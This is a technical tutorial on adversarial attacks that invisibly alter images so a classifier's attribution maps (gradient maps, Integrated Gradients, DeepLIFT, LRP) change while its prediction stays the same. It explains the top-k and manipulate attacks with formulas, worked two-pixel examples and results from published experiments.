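# Top-k and Manipulate Attacks on Neural-Network Explanations

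## Attribution maps and what it means to attack one

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it mattered to a neural network's prediction. Researchers also call the map an explanation or a saliency map. An attribution method computes the map from the network and the image, and the result usually appears as a heatmap over the image. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the bright pixels lie on the dog's head, then the head mattered more to the prediction than the grass around it, at least by that method's measure.

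An attack on an attribution map changes the image so slightly that a person sees no difference. The network still predicts the same class, but the map now highlights other pixels. The top-k attack lowers the attribution of the k pixels that scored highest before the attack. The manipulate attack makes the whole map look more like a picture the attacker chose.

Suppose a network classifies a pathology image as malignant, and a physician reads the attribution map to see which part of the tissue led to that result. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out that the physician might then investigate, biopsy or treat the highlighted section. An attacker can invisibly alter the image so that the map highlights a different section while the network still predicts "malignant". The physician may then biopsy the wrong place even though the classification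 is correct.

Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, illustrate the same danger with a COVID-19 patient's chest X-ray. After an invisible change to the image, the network still detects the infection, but the map is distorted. The harm to patients is hypothetical in these papers, but researchers have made maps with physicians in mind. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed attribution maps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, and the researchers thought retina specialists might consult such maps when grading borderline cases.

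### The attribution methods

Given an image $x$, an image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The methods below all start from the score of the predicted class.

The simplest of them is the gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at it from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight $w_i$ shows directly how important pixel $i$ is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

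$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A tiny change to a pixel with a large derivative would change the score a lot. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. Colour images have three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues assign each pixel the largest absolute derivative of the three.

Gradient maps tend to look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply, and checked this on a single pixel by moving an image slightly in a random direction. The first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for that pixel still changed considerably. An attacker instead searches for a direction that distorts the map.

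Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \, \partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i$. In a linear classifier, this product is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If 0 represents black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network classifies the ball correctly.

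Both methods break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so the gradient map gives no credit to the only input the function has. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and averages the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

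$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. For any number of pixels, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

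SmoothGrad deals with the noise instead. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues preferred a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, so their comparison shows that smoothed maps look more coherent to people, but it cannot show whether those maps are also truer to the network.

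The targets of these attacks also include DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes credit for the difference back to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes the output for the predicted class backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels.

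### The general problem

Ghorbani and colleagues set out the attack as a constrained optimisation problem. Let $I(x)$ be the attribution map of image $x$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the attacker adds to the image. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{Prediction}(x + \delta) = \mathrm{Prediction}(x)$$

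The function $D$ measures how different the two maps are, for example by counting how many of the k highest-scoring pixels drop out of the top k. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The last condition keeps the predicted label the same. Ghorbani and colleagues also rescale every map so that its scores add up to 1. Otherwise, an attacker could make $D$ large by doubling every score, even though the ranking of the pixels would stay the same.

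Sometimes the attacker wants to produce a particular map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) choose a target map and search for an altered image whose map comes close to it. In one demonstration, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". The change to the image must again be too small to notice, but now all the class probabilities must stay roughly the same, not just the predicted class. A fall in the network's confidence in "dog" from 95 to 40 per cent would violate this condition even if "dog" remained the predicted class.

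*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a definition that can cover both versions. The attacker minimises a loss of their own choosing, within the budget and without changing the predicted class, so a different loss gives a different attack. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), sorts attacks by what they do to the map. A targeted attack has one best outcome, the target map itself, while an untargeted attack can succeed with many different maps. The thesis counts top-k attacks as untargeted because the exact ranking of the remaining pixels hardly affects whether they succeed.

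Ghorbani and colleagues use "targeted" for an attack that raises the share of attribution inside a chosen region of the image, without specifying the rest of the map. "Target-region attack" is a less confusing name.

The attack produces an altered image that looks like the original and receives the same label but has a different attribution map. The new map can still be correct, since a gradient map of the altered image contains the correct derivatives at that image. A physician who has only the altered image cannot tell from the label that it was changed.

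### What the attacker knows and controls

Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its weights and the attribution method in use. The attacker needs this knowledge to change the image in small steps, each in a direction that moves the map towards the attacker's goal. To find that direction, the attacker differentiates the map with respect to the pixels. A gradient map already consists of derivatives, so this means taking second derivatives of the network's score. An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot compute these directly and has to use another method.

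Ghorbani and colleagues state the problem for a network with fixed weights, so the attacker can change only the image. According to Noppel, the attacker can either create and submit the altered image or intercept somebody else's image and alter it before it reaches the network.

Complete knowledge of the network is a strong assumption for an outsider who wants to mislead a hospital, but not for a researcher testing an attribution method. The researcher already has the network and wants to know how far the map can move in a bad case. Such changes also matter, according to Ghorbani and colleagues, because measurement biases might produce them without an attacker.

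### Attacks that are easy to confuse with these

An ordinary adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes the network predict the wrong class. An attack on an attribution map uses much the same technique, but changes the map while preserving the prediction. Jyoti and colleagues also describe a "trust attack", which changes the prediction while keeping the map looking the same. A network can resist adversarial examples well and still have maps that are easy to change. Checking the predicted labels will not reveal this problem, because Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks don't change them.

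Other attacks alter the network. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) distinguishes changes to the input from model manipulation, where the attacker fine-tunes the weights to change the maps while keeping the predictions about as accurate. It also lists data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and backdoors. In one kind of backdoor that Noppel studies, the network gives normal predictions and maps until a particular pattern appears in the image, and then produces the output the attacker planned. Model manipulation, data poisoning and backdoors all require access to the network or its training data. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy could expose a tampered network, but it would not detect a top-k or manipulate attack, which leaves the weights unchanged.

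The names of these attacks are confusing. The manipulate attack changes only the image, so it is not a case of model manipulation. "Top-k fooling" is more confusing because Jyoti and colleagues use it for an attack on the input, while one of the works Noppel groups under the same phrase alters the model.

"Top-k" also has an older meaning in image classification, where it refers to the k labels that a classifier ranks highest. Simonyan and colleagues report that their network's top-ranked label was wrong for 39.7 per cent of the images in a validation set, and that the correct label was missing from the top five for 17.7 per cent. An attack on top-k predictions tries to change which labels are in the top k, and k is usually small. In the top-k attack on attribution maps, k counts pixels or other input features, and the predicted label must not change. Ghorbani and colleagues measure the attack's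 effect on the top 1,000 features.

### Where the two attacks came from

Baniecki and Biecek credit a 2017 paper by Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on explanations. The paper introduced the top-k attack, the target-region attack and the mass-centre attack, which moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and tested them on gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a map match a chosen one instead of only disturbing it, and did so for six attribution methods and four network architectures. Wang and colleagues named this attack "manipulate" in 2020 and presented it as an improvement on the target-region attack. They tested both it and the top-k attack on three image datasets to find out which attribution methods and training methods make the maps harder to change.

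## The top-k attack, step by step

The top-k attack changes the image in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the attribution of the pixels that scored highest at the start. Ghorbani and colleagues give it as Algorithm 1 in their paper. The attacker supplies the image $x$, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the number of pixels $k$, the number of steps $P$, the step size $\alpha$ and an attribution method.

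### The algorithm

The attacker begins by normalising the attribution map $I(x)$, so that every pixel's score becomes its share of the total:

$$R_i(x) = \frac{|I_i(x)|}{\sum_j |I_j(x)|}$$

Because of the absolute values, a pixel that counts strongly against the predicted class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. The shares add up to 1, so any attribution that some pixels lose must go to others.

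Next, the attacker notes which $k$ pixels have the largest shares in the original map. This set, $B$, stays the same for the rest of the attack, even if other pixels overtake its members. For an altered image $\tilde{x}$, the dissimilarity between the new map and the original is

$$D(x, \tilde{x}) = -\sum_{i \in B} R_i(\tilde{x})$$

The sum is the share of attribution that the original top $k$ pixels have in the new map. The minus sign makes the dissimilarity $D$ larger when that share is smaller. Suppose an image has four pixels with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $k$ is 2. Then $B$ contains the first two pixels, and $D$ starts at −0.7. If altering the image changes the shares to 0.2, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.3, $D$ rises to −0.35, and the two pixels in $B$ now rank third and fourth.

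The attack reduces the share held by $B$ rather than directly maximising the number of pixels that drop out of the top $k$. That number stays the same under almost every tiny change to the image and then jumps when two pixels swap places, so its gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. The share held by $B$ can change gradually, but it can also fall without any pixel leaving the top $k$. With shares of 0.3, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22, for example, $D$ is −0.55, but the same two pixels are still the top two.

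The loop starts from the original image, $x^{(0)} = x$, and repeats one update $P$ times:

$$x^{(p)} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big( x^{(p-1)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla D(x, x^{(p-1)})\big) \Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla D$ contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the dissimilarity changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each number to its direction, +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly $\alpha$, whether its derivative is large or small. This suits a budget that limits each value separately. If no value may move by more than $\alpha$ in one step, and $D$ is close to linear over that distance, the largest gain comes from moving every value the full distance in the direction that increases $D$.

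Clipping enforces the budget by moving any pixel value past the limit back to it. The limit has to apply to the total change from the original image, not just to the latest step. To ensure this, Wang and colleagues adapted the code that Ghorbani's team released, replacing its clipping function with a projection.

After the last step, the attacker discards any of the $P$ altered images whose predicted label changed and keeps the remaining image with the largest dissimilarity. The last image is not always the best, because fixed-size steps can overshoot.

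The label does not affect the direction of the steps. An image can lose its original label at step 40 and regain it at step 60, and the loop continues in between. If all $P$ images have the wrong label, the attack fails.

### Why ReLU networks need softplus

For a gradient map, computing $\nabla D$ takes second derivatives of the score, and in a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere.

The graph of ReLU consists of two straight lines, one with slope 0 and one with slope 1. As long as no neuron crosses from one line to the other, the class score is a linear function of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, as Wang and colleagues show in their supplement. The gradient map is then $w$, and a tiny change to the image does not alter it. When a neuron crosses, the map can jump to a new value, but its derivative is still zero on either side of the jump. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack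 never changes the image, even when a slightly larger change would easily have altered the map.

Ghorbani and colleagues get round the problem by replacing ReLU with softplus while they compute the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues, who use the same remedy for the manipulate attack, write the function as

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Softplus has slope $\sigma(\beta z) = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Its second derivative is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,(1 - \sigma(\beta z))$, which is always positive. The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely softplus follows ReLU.

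The attacker keeps the network's weights the same and uses the softplus version only to search for the altered image. The attacker then gives that image to the original ReLU network and checks the resulting label and map. A change that works on one version may not work on the other, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that images made this way were effective against the ReLU network.

The attack's success depends partly on how closely the softplus network approximates the ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the two networks' gradient maps and found that the approximation was good when $\beta$ was large. They had to use larger values for DenseNet-121 than for their other three architectures, because at smaller values the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map.

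For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, $\nabla D$ can be nonzero even for a ReLU network, but only because changing a pixel changes the number that multiplies its derivative. The attacker still needs softplus to compute how the derivatives themselves change.

### An example with two pixels

A network with two inputs and a single ReLU is small enough to attack by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

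If $x_1$ is the larger input, the ReLU passes on the difference and the output is $x_1$. Otherwise the ReLU gives 0 and the output is $x_2$. The network therefore computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Let $f$ be the score of the predicted class, and let the image be $(0.51, 0.49)$. The attacker uses $k = 1$, a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.02.

At the start, $x_1$ is larger, so the output is 0.51 and the gradient map is $(1, 0)$. The first pixel has all the attribution, and $B$ contains only that pixel. A tiny change to either input leaves the map at $(1, 0)$, so $\nabla D$ is $(0, 0)$. With ReLU, the attack would never move from $(0.51, 0.49)$.

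With softplus and $\beta = 50$, the gradient map becomes $(s, 1 - s)$, where $s = \sigma\big(50(x_1 - x_2)\big)$. Both entries are positive and they add up to 1, so the map needs no normalising. The dissimilarity is $D = -s$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla D = 50\, s\,(1 - s) \cdot (-1, +1)$$

The sign is $(-1, +1)$ at every point, so each step lowers the first pixel by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01.

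| Step | Image | Softplus map | $\nabla D$ | ReLU output | ReLU gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.73, 0.27) | (−9.8, 9.8) | 0.51 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (−12.5, 12.5) | 0.50 | undefined |
| 2 | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.27, 0.73) | (−9.8, 9.8) | 0.51 | (0, 1) |

After the first step the inputs are equal, which puts the ReLU at its corner, where it has no derivative. After the second step the output is back at 0.51, but the ReLU gradient map has flipped from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so all the attribution has moved to the other pixel. If a second class had a constant score of 0.4, the predicted label would have stayed the same at every step. A third step would reach $(0.48, 0.52)$, and clipping would bring the image back to $(0.49, 0.51)$.

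The example also shows the effect of $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the softplus map at the start is about $(0.505, 0.495)$, far from the ReLU map of $(1, 0)$. The attack would still step in the right direction here, but in a large network it would be relying on a poor approximation of the ReLU map. With $\beta = 1000$, the softplus map is almost exactly $(1, 0)$, but the entries of $\nabla D$ shrink to about 0.000002 in size. Single-precision arithmetic can round them to zero, and then the attack is stuck again.

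Now suppose someone changes each pixel by 0.02 up or down at random. The map flips only if the first pixel goes down and the second goes up, so the random change has a one-in-four chance of doing what the attack does in two steps. A random change is far less likely to work on an image with tens of thousands of pixels, since random signs will match the attacker's direction on only about half of the pixels.

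### The mass-centre and target-region attacks

The other two attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues use the same loop with a different definition of $D$. The mass-centre attack treats the attribution map as a sheet whose weight at each pixel is that pixel's share. Its centre of mass is the average position of the pixels, weighted by their shares:

$$C(x) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} R_{ij}(x) \begin{pmatrix} i \\ j \end{pmatrix}$$

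Here $i$ and $j$ are the coordinates of a pixel. The dissimilarity is the distance that this centre has moved:

$$D(x, \tilde{x}) = \big\| C(\tilde{x}) - C(x) \big\|_2$$

If half the attribution is at position (10, 10) and half at (30, 10), the centre of mass is at (20, 10). Moving all the attribution to (30, 10) would shift the centre by 10 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this quantity because the centre of mass often captures a user's attention.

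The formula doesn't work at the first step because the altered image is still identical to the original. The distance between them is zero, and a distance has no gradient at zero. A program has to start from a slightly different image, for example by adding a little random noise to the original.

For the target-region attack, $D$ is the share of attribution inside the chosen region $A$:

$$D(x, \tilde{x}) = \sum_{i \in A} R_i(\tilde{x})$$

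The region does not have to contain anything relevant to the prediction. *DANCE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a 4 × 4 square in the bottom-right corner of the image when testing its own attribution method. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) picks the region at random. It also writes the top-k and target-region attacks as one update rule with two choices of $D$, and applies both attacks to maps from layer-wise relevance propagation.

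The top-k attack is a special case of the target-region attack. Since the shares add up to 1, lowering the share of the pixels in $B$ is the same as raising the share of all the pixels outside it. In practice, the top-k attack has more freedom because it can move attribution to any pixels outside $B$, usually most of the image, while a 4 × 4 target region has only 16 pixels to receive it.

The 2017 version of Algorithm 1 contained the top-k and mass-centre attacks. Ghorbani and colleagues added the target-region attack when they revised the paper in November 2018, before it was published at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2019.

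### The original experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues ran their main experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomly picked 512 test images that SqueezeNet, a compact pre-trained network, classified correctly. They attacked gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, using 300 steps of size 0.5. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction uses up a budget of 8 after 16 steps, so the attack has plenty of steps left to reverse changes that turn out badly.

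For Integrated Gradients, they averaged derivatives over 100 points between the baseline and the image. Over 300 steps, that makes 30,000 sets of derivatives per image, not counting the second derivatives, so attacking this method takes much more computation than attacking a gradient map. They used the average value of each colour channel, instead of black, as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and the reference image for DeepLIFT.

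They compared the maps before and after each attack with two measures. Top-k intersection, here with $k = 1000$, is the fraction of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that are still among the 1,000 highest after the attack. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels by score. It is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

They also added or subtracted the full budget at random for each pixel, to measure how much of the effect any change of that size would have. Clipping limits the attack's change to each pixel to the budget, so the random change is never smaller than the attack's. If the attack does more damage, the reason must be the direction of its change.

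With a budget of 8, random changes alone left fewer than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000, on average, for all three attribution methods. Two unrelated maps would share far fewer, about 2 per cent, because an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 has about 50,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that people should be cautious about reading meaning into single pixels or small groups of them.

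The top-k and mass-centre attacks had a much larger effect than the random changes on both measures, and the maps changed significantly even with a budget of 2. The two attacks performed about equally well, even though only the top-k attack aims directly at the highest-scoring pixels. Moving the centre of mass evidently pushes many of the same pixels down the ranking.

Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack and the most stable under random changes, possibly because it averages over a path whose starting point, the baseline, the attacker cannot move. When the image changes by $\delta$, the point halfway along the path changes by only $\delta/2$, and points near the baseline hardly change. The attacks still damaged Integrated Gradients far more than random changes did.

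The two attacks differed more in how the maps looked. The mass-centre attack moved the centre of mass further, and Ghorbani and colleagues judged that it also changed the maps most visibly. Of their measures, the shift in the centre of mass agreed best with how different two maps looked to them. Random changes gave a low top-k intersection but only reshuffled small patches of high attribution and left the map's overall shape much the same, so a low intersection does not guarantee that a person would see a different map.

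Three photographs, one for each attribution method, illustrate the mass-centre attack. With a budget of 8, the predicted label stayed the same and SqueezeNet's confidence in it rose, so checking for a drop in confidence would not have revealed the attack in these cases.

They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, with a network they trained themselves. It had six convolutional layers followed by a layer of 1,024 neurons, and classified 73 per cent of the test images correctly. With $k = 100$, the top-k and mass-centre attacks were again about equally effective and both beat random changes, and Integrated Gradients was again the most robust explanation method.

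The CIFAR-10 maps were harder to change than the ImageNet maps. Ghorbani and colleagues take this to support their analysis of second derivatives, which suggests that images with more pixels have more fragile maps. But the two networks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size. The top-k intersections are also hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, the top 100 pixels make up about 10 per cent of the image, so two unrelated maps would share about 10 per cent of their top pixels, compared with 2 per cent on ImageNet.

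Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction in terms of training images instead of pixels. An influence function estimates how much the network's error on a test image would change if a given training image counted for more or less during training. They trained only the last layer of a pre-trained Inception v3 network, using 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers. The attack needed only one step along the sign of a gradient and aimed to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images.

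Across 200 test images attacked with a budget of 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. The influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, while random changes of about 10 lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8. In one case, the network classified a sunflower correctly before and after the attack, with more confidence after it. The training images that best explained the prediction changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

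## The manipulate attack, step by step

The top-k attack only has to move attribution away from the pixels that had most of it, and it doesn't matter where the attribution goes. In the manipulate attack, the attacker chooses a target for the whole map in advance. Dombrowski and colleagues require a map close to the target, a nearly constant output and an unnoticeable change to the image. The formula that the attacker minimises includes only the first two requirements.

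### The loss

Let $T$ be the target map, $\tilde{x}$ the altered image, and $g(x)$ the network's whole output for image $x$, with one number per class. The loss is

$$L(\tilde{x}) = \big\| I(\tilde{x}) - T \big\|^2 + \gamma \, \big\| g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \big\|^2$$

The first term, the map term, is the sum of the squared differences between the current map and the target at each pixel. It is zero only when every pixel has exactly the score the attacker wants.

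The second term, the output term, does the same for the class probabilities. Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "fox", and after the image is changed it gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The label and the confidence in it are unchanged, but the other two probabilities have each moved by 0.1, so the squared change is 0.02. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term relative to the mismatch between the maps.

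A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, asked in a published review whether the plus sign before $\gamma$ should be a minus. The plus is correct. The attacker minimises the loss, so a change in the output has to increase the loss.

The loss does not limit how much the image changes. Dombrowski and colleagues start from the original image, search for a solution nearby, and measure the change afterwards. Later versions of the attack restrict the change. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adds a third term for the distance between the altered image and the original. It also penalises only changes in the predicted class's score, so the other classes' scores can change freely. Wang and colleagues, in a shortened version made for benchmarks, keep the original two terms but set a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

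### Where the target map comes from

The target $T$ is usually the attribution map of another image, computed with the same network and attribution method. In the main demonstration by Dombrowski and colleagues, the target is the map of a cat photograph, and the attacker alters a photograph of a dog until its map shows the outline of the cat. A target made this way has the typical texture of the method's maps, and at least one image, the cat photograph, is known to produce it. The attacker has to find out whether any image close to the dog photograph also produces it.

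A target can also be an ordinary picture, such as an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated". The attacker uses each pixel's brightness as its score and rescales the scores to add up to 1, as they do in a real map. No photograph would normally have such a map, so this is a harder test of how much control the attacker has.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can manipulate maps arbitrarily. The evidence is much stronger for targets taken from other photographs, which have measured results, than for the written sentence, which is a single demonstration. "Arbitrarily" also refers to the choice of target, not the size of the change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, credits Dombrowski's and Ghorbani's teams with showing that the distance between the two maps can be made arbitrarily large. That can't be true of the maps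 in these experiments, because their scores are all at least 0 and add up to 1, so the distance between two maps is never more than $\sqrt{2}$.

### The search

The attacker minimises the loss by gradient descent, starting from $x^{(0)} = x$:

$$x^{(p)} = \mathrm{clamp}\Big( x^{(p-1)} - \eta \, \nabla L\big(x^{(p-1)}\big) \Big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the steps. Unlike in the top-k attack, pixels with larger derivatives change more, and the steps get shorter as the loss flattens.

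Clamping keeps the result a valid image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a step would take one to 1.03, clamping sets it to 1. This is a much weaker restriction than clipping to a perturbation budget, since it would still allow a black pixel to turn white. The attacker clamps after every step because a single correction at the end could spoil a map that the search had already matched to the target. After an earlier correction, the remaining steps can make up for the damage.

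As in the top-k attack, the attacker searches with softplus in place of ReLU and then tests the finished image on the original network. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising $\beta$ during the search. With $P$ steps in total, the value at step $p$ is

$$\beta(p) = 10 \cdot \left(\frac{100}{10}\right)^{p/P}$$

The softplus parameter $\beta$ starts at 10, reaches about 32 halfway through, and ends at 100. This increase helps, plausibly because a small $\beta$ gives the attacker a usable slope at the beginning and a large $\beta$ makes the softplus map match the ReLU map more closely by the end. The attack keeps $\beta$ fixed for layer-wise relevance propagation, where raising it did not speed up the search. The rules of that method don't explicitly use the derivative of ReLU, so the vanishing second derivative problem does not arise in the same way.

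The attacker needs a differentiable attribution method. Gan and colleagues left out sampling methods such as LIME, which estimates importance by hiding parts of the image at random and watching how the output changes. These methods provide no gradient of the map for the attacker to follow.

### The two-pixel network again

The network $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from the previous section computes the larger of two pixels. At $(0.51, 0.49)$ its gradient map is $(1, 0)$. Let the target map be $(0, 1)$, with $\beta = 50$ and $\gamma = 1$.

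The softplus map is again $(s, 1 - s)$, so the map term is $s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$. At the start, $s$ is 0.73 and the map term is about 1.07. The output term is 0 because the image has not changed yet. The gradient of the loss is about $(28.7, -28.7)$. With a learning rate of 0.0007, one step lowers the first pixel and raises the second by 0.02 each, which changes the image to $(0.49, 0.51)$. The table also gives the point halfway through this step and a point beyond it in the same direction.

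| Image | Softplus map | Map term | Softplus output | Output term | ReLU gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.73, 0.27) | 1.07 | 0.5163 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.5139 | 0.000006 | undefined |
| (0.49, 0.51) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.14 | 0.5163 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0.48, 0.52) | (0.12, 0.88) | 0.03 | 0.5225 | 0.00004 | (0, 1) |

At $(0.49, 0.51)$ the map term has fallen to 0.14 and the output is the same as at the start. The attack is already complete on the ReLU network, because the gradient map matches the target exactly and the output is still 0.51.

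The softplus map has not reached the target, so the search continues. At $(0.48, 0.52)$ the map term is smaller, but the output has begun to rise. A large $\gamma$ would only redirect the search towards images with the original output, such as $(0.47, 0.514)$, where the output is 0.5161 and the map term is down to 0.02. From there the attacker can keep the second pixel almost unchanged and go on darkening the first. The loss is practically zero at $(0, 0.516)$, where the first pixel is black and anybody could see the change. Gradient descent would take a very long time to get that far because the slope becomes tiny, but the loss does not rule it out. This is why a benchmark that compares attacks at equal strength needs a separate budget.

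### Why the map term needs a huge weight

In practice, Dombrowski and colleagues weight each term separately instead of using a single $\gamma$. For all six attribution methods in their main experiment, their supplement lists a weight of $10^{11}$ for the map and $10^6$ for the second term. Wang and colleagues report the same two numbers as the defaults and call them $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. These are unrelated to the $\beta$ of softplus, although Dombrowski and colleagues use $\beta_0$ for the starting value of that parameter.

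The numbers make sense given how small the scores in a map are. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so if their scores add up to 1, the average score is about 0.00002. If the current map differs from the target by about that much at a typical pixel, the mean squared error between the maps is $4 \times 10^{-10}$. If the vector of class probabilities has moved by a distance of 0.2, a considerable change, the squared distance is 0.04, which averages to $4 \times 10^{-5}$ over ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

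With equal weights, the output term would be 100,000 times larger than the map term, and gradient descent would barely optimize the map term. Weights of $10^{11}$ on the map term and $10^6$ on the output term bring both to 40.

The weights multiply mean squared errors, while the loss above uses sums of squares. With sums, the equivalent $\gamma$ is about 0.0005. The supplement describes the second weight as applying to the error of "the images". This presumably means the network's outputs for the images, since the loss has no term that compares the images themselves.

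| Network and dataset | Attribution method | Steps | Map weight | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 500 | $10^{11}$ | $10^6$ |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | the five other methods | 1,500 | $10^{11}$ | $10^6$ |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (comparison of networks) | gradient map | 1,500 | $10^{11}$ | 10 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, ImageNet | gradient map | 2,000 | $10^{11}$ | 10 |
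| AlexNet, ImageNet | gradient map | 4,000 | $10^{11}$ | 10 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | layer-wise relevance propagation | 1,500 | $10^7$ | $10^2$ |

The map weight for CIFAR-10 is 10,000 times smaller. Its images have only 1,024 pixels, so the average score per pixel is about 0.001 and its square is some 2,400 times larger than on ImageNet. The output weight in the comparison of networks is probably only 10 for a similar reason. Dombrowski and colleagues held constant the class scores that the network later converts to probabilities. Those scores can be much larger than 1, so changes in them need less weight.

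### How to tell whether the map matches the target

Top-k intersection is of little use here because the attacker wants every pixel's score to match the target map, not only to change which pixels score highest. Dombrowski and colleagues use three other measures to compare both the final map with the target and the altered image with the original.

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences, and 0 means a perfect match. The Pearson correlation measures whether two maps are high and low in the same places:

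$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}}$$

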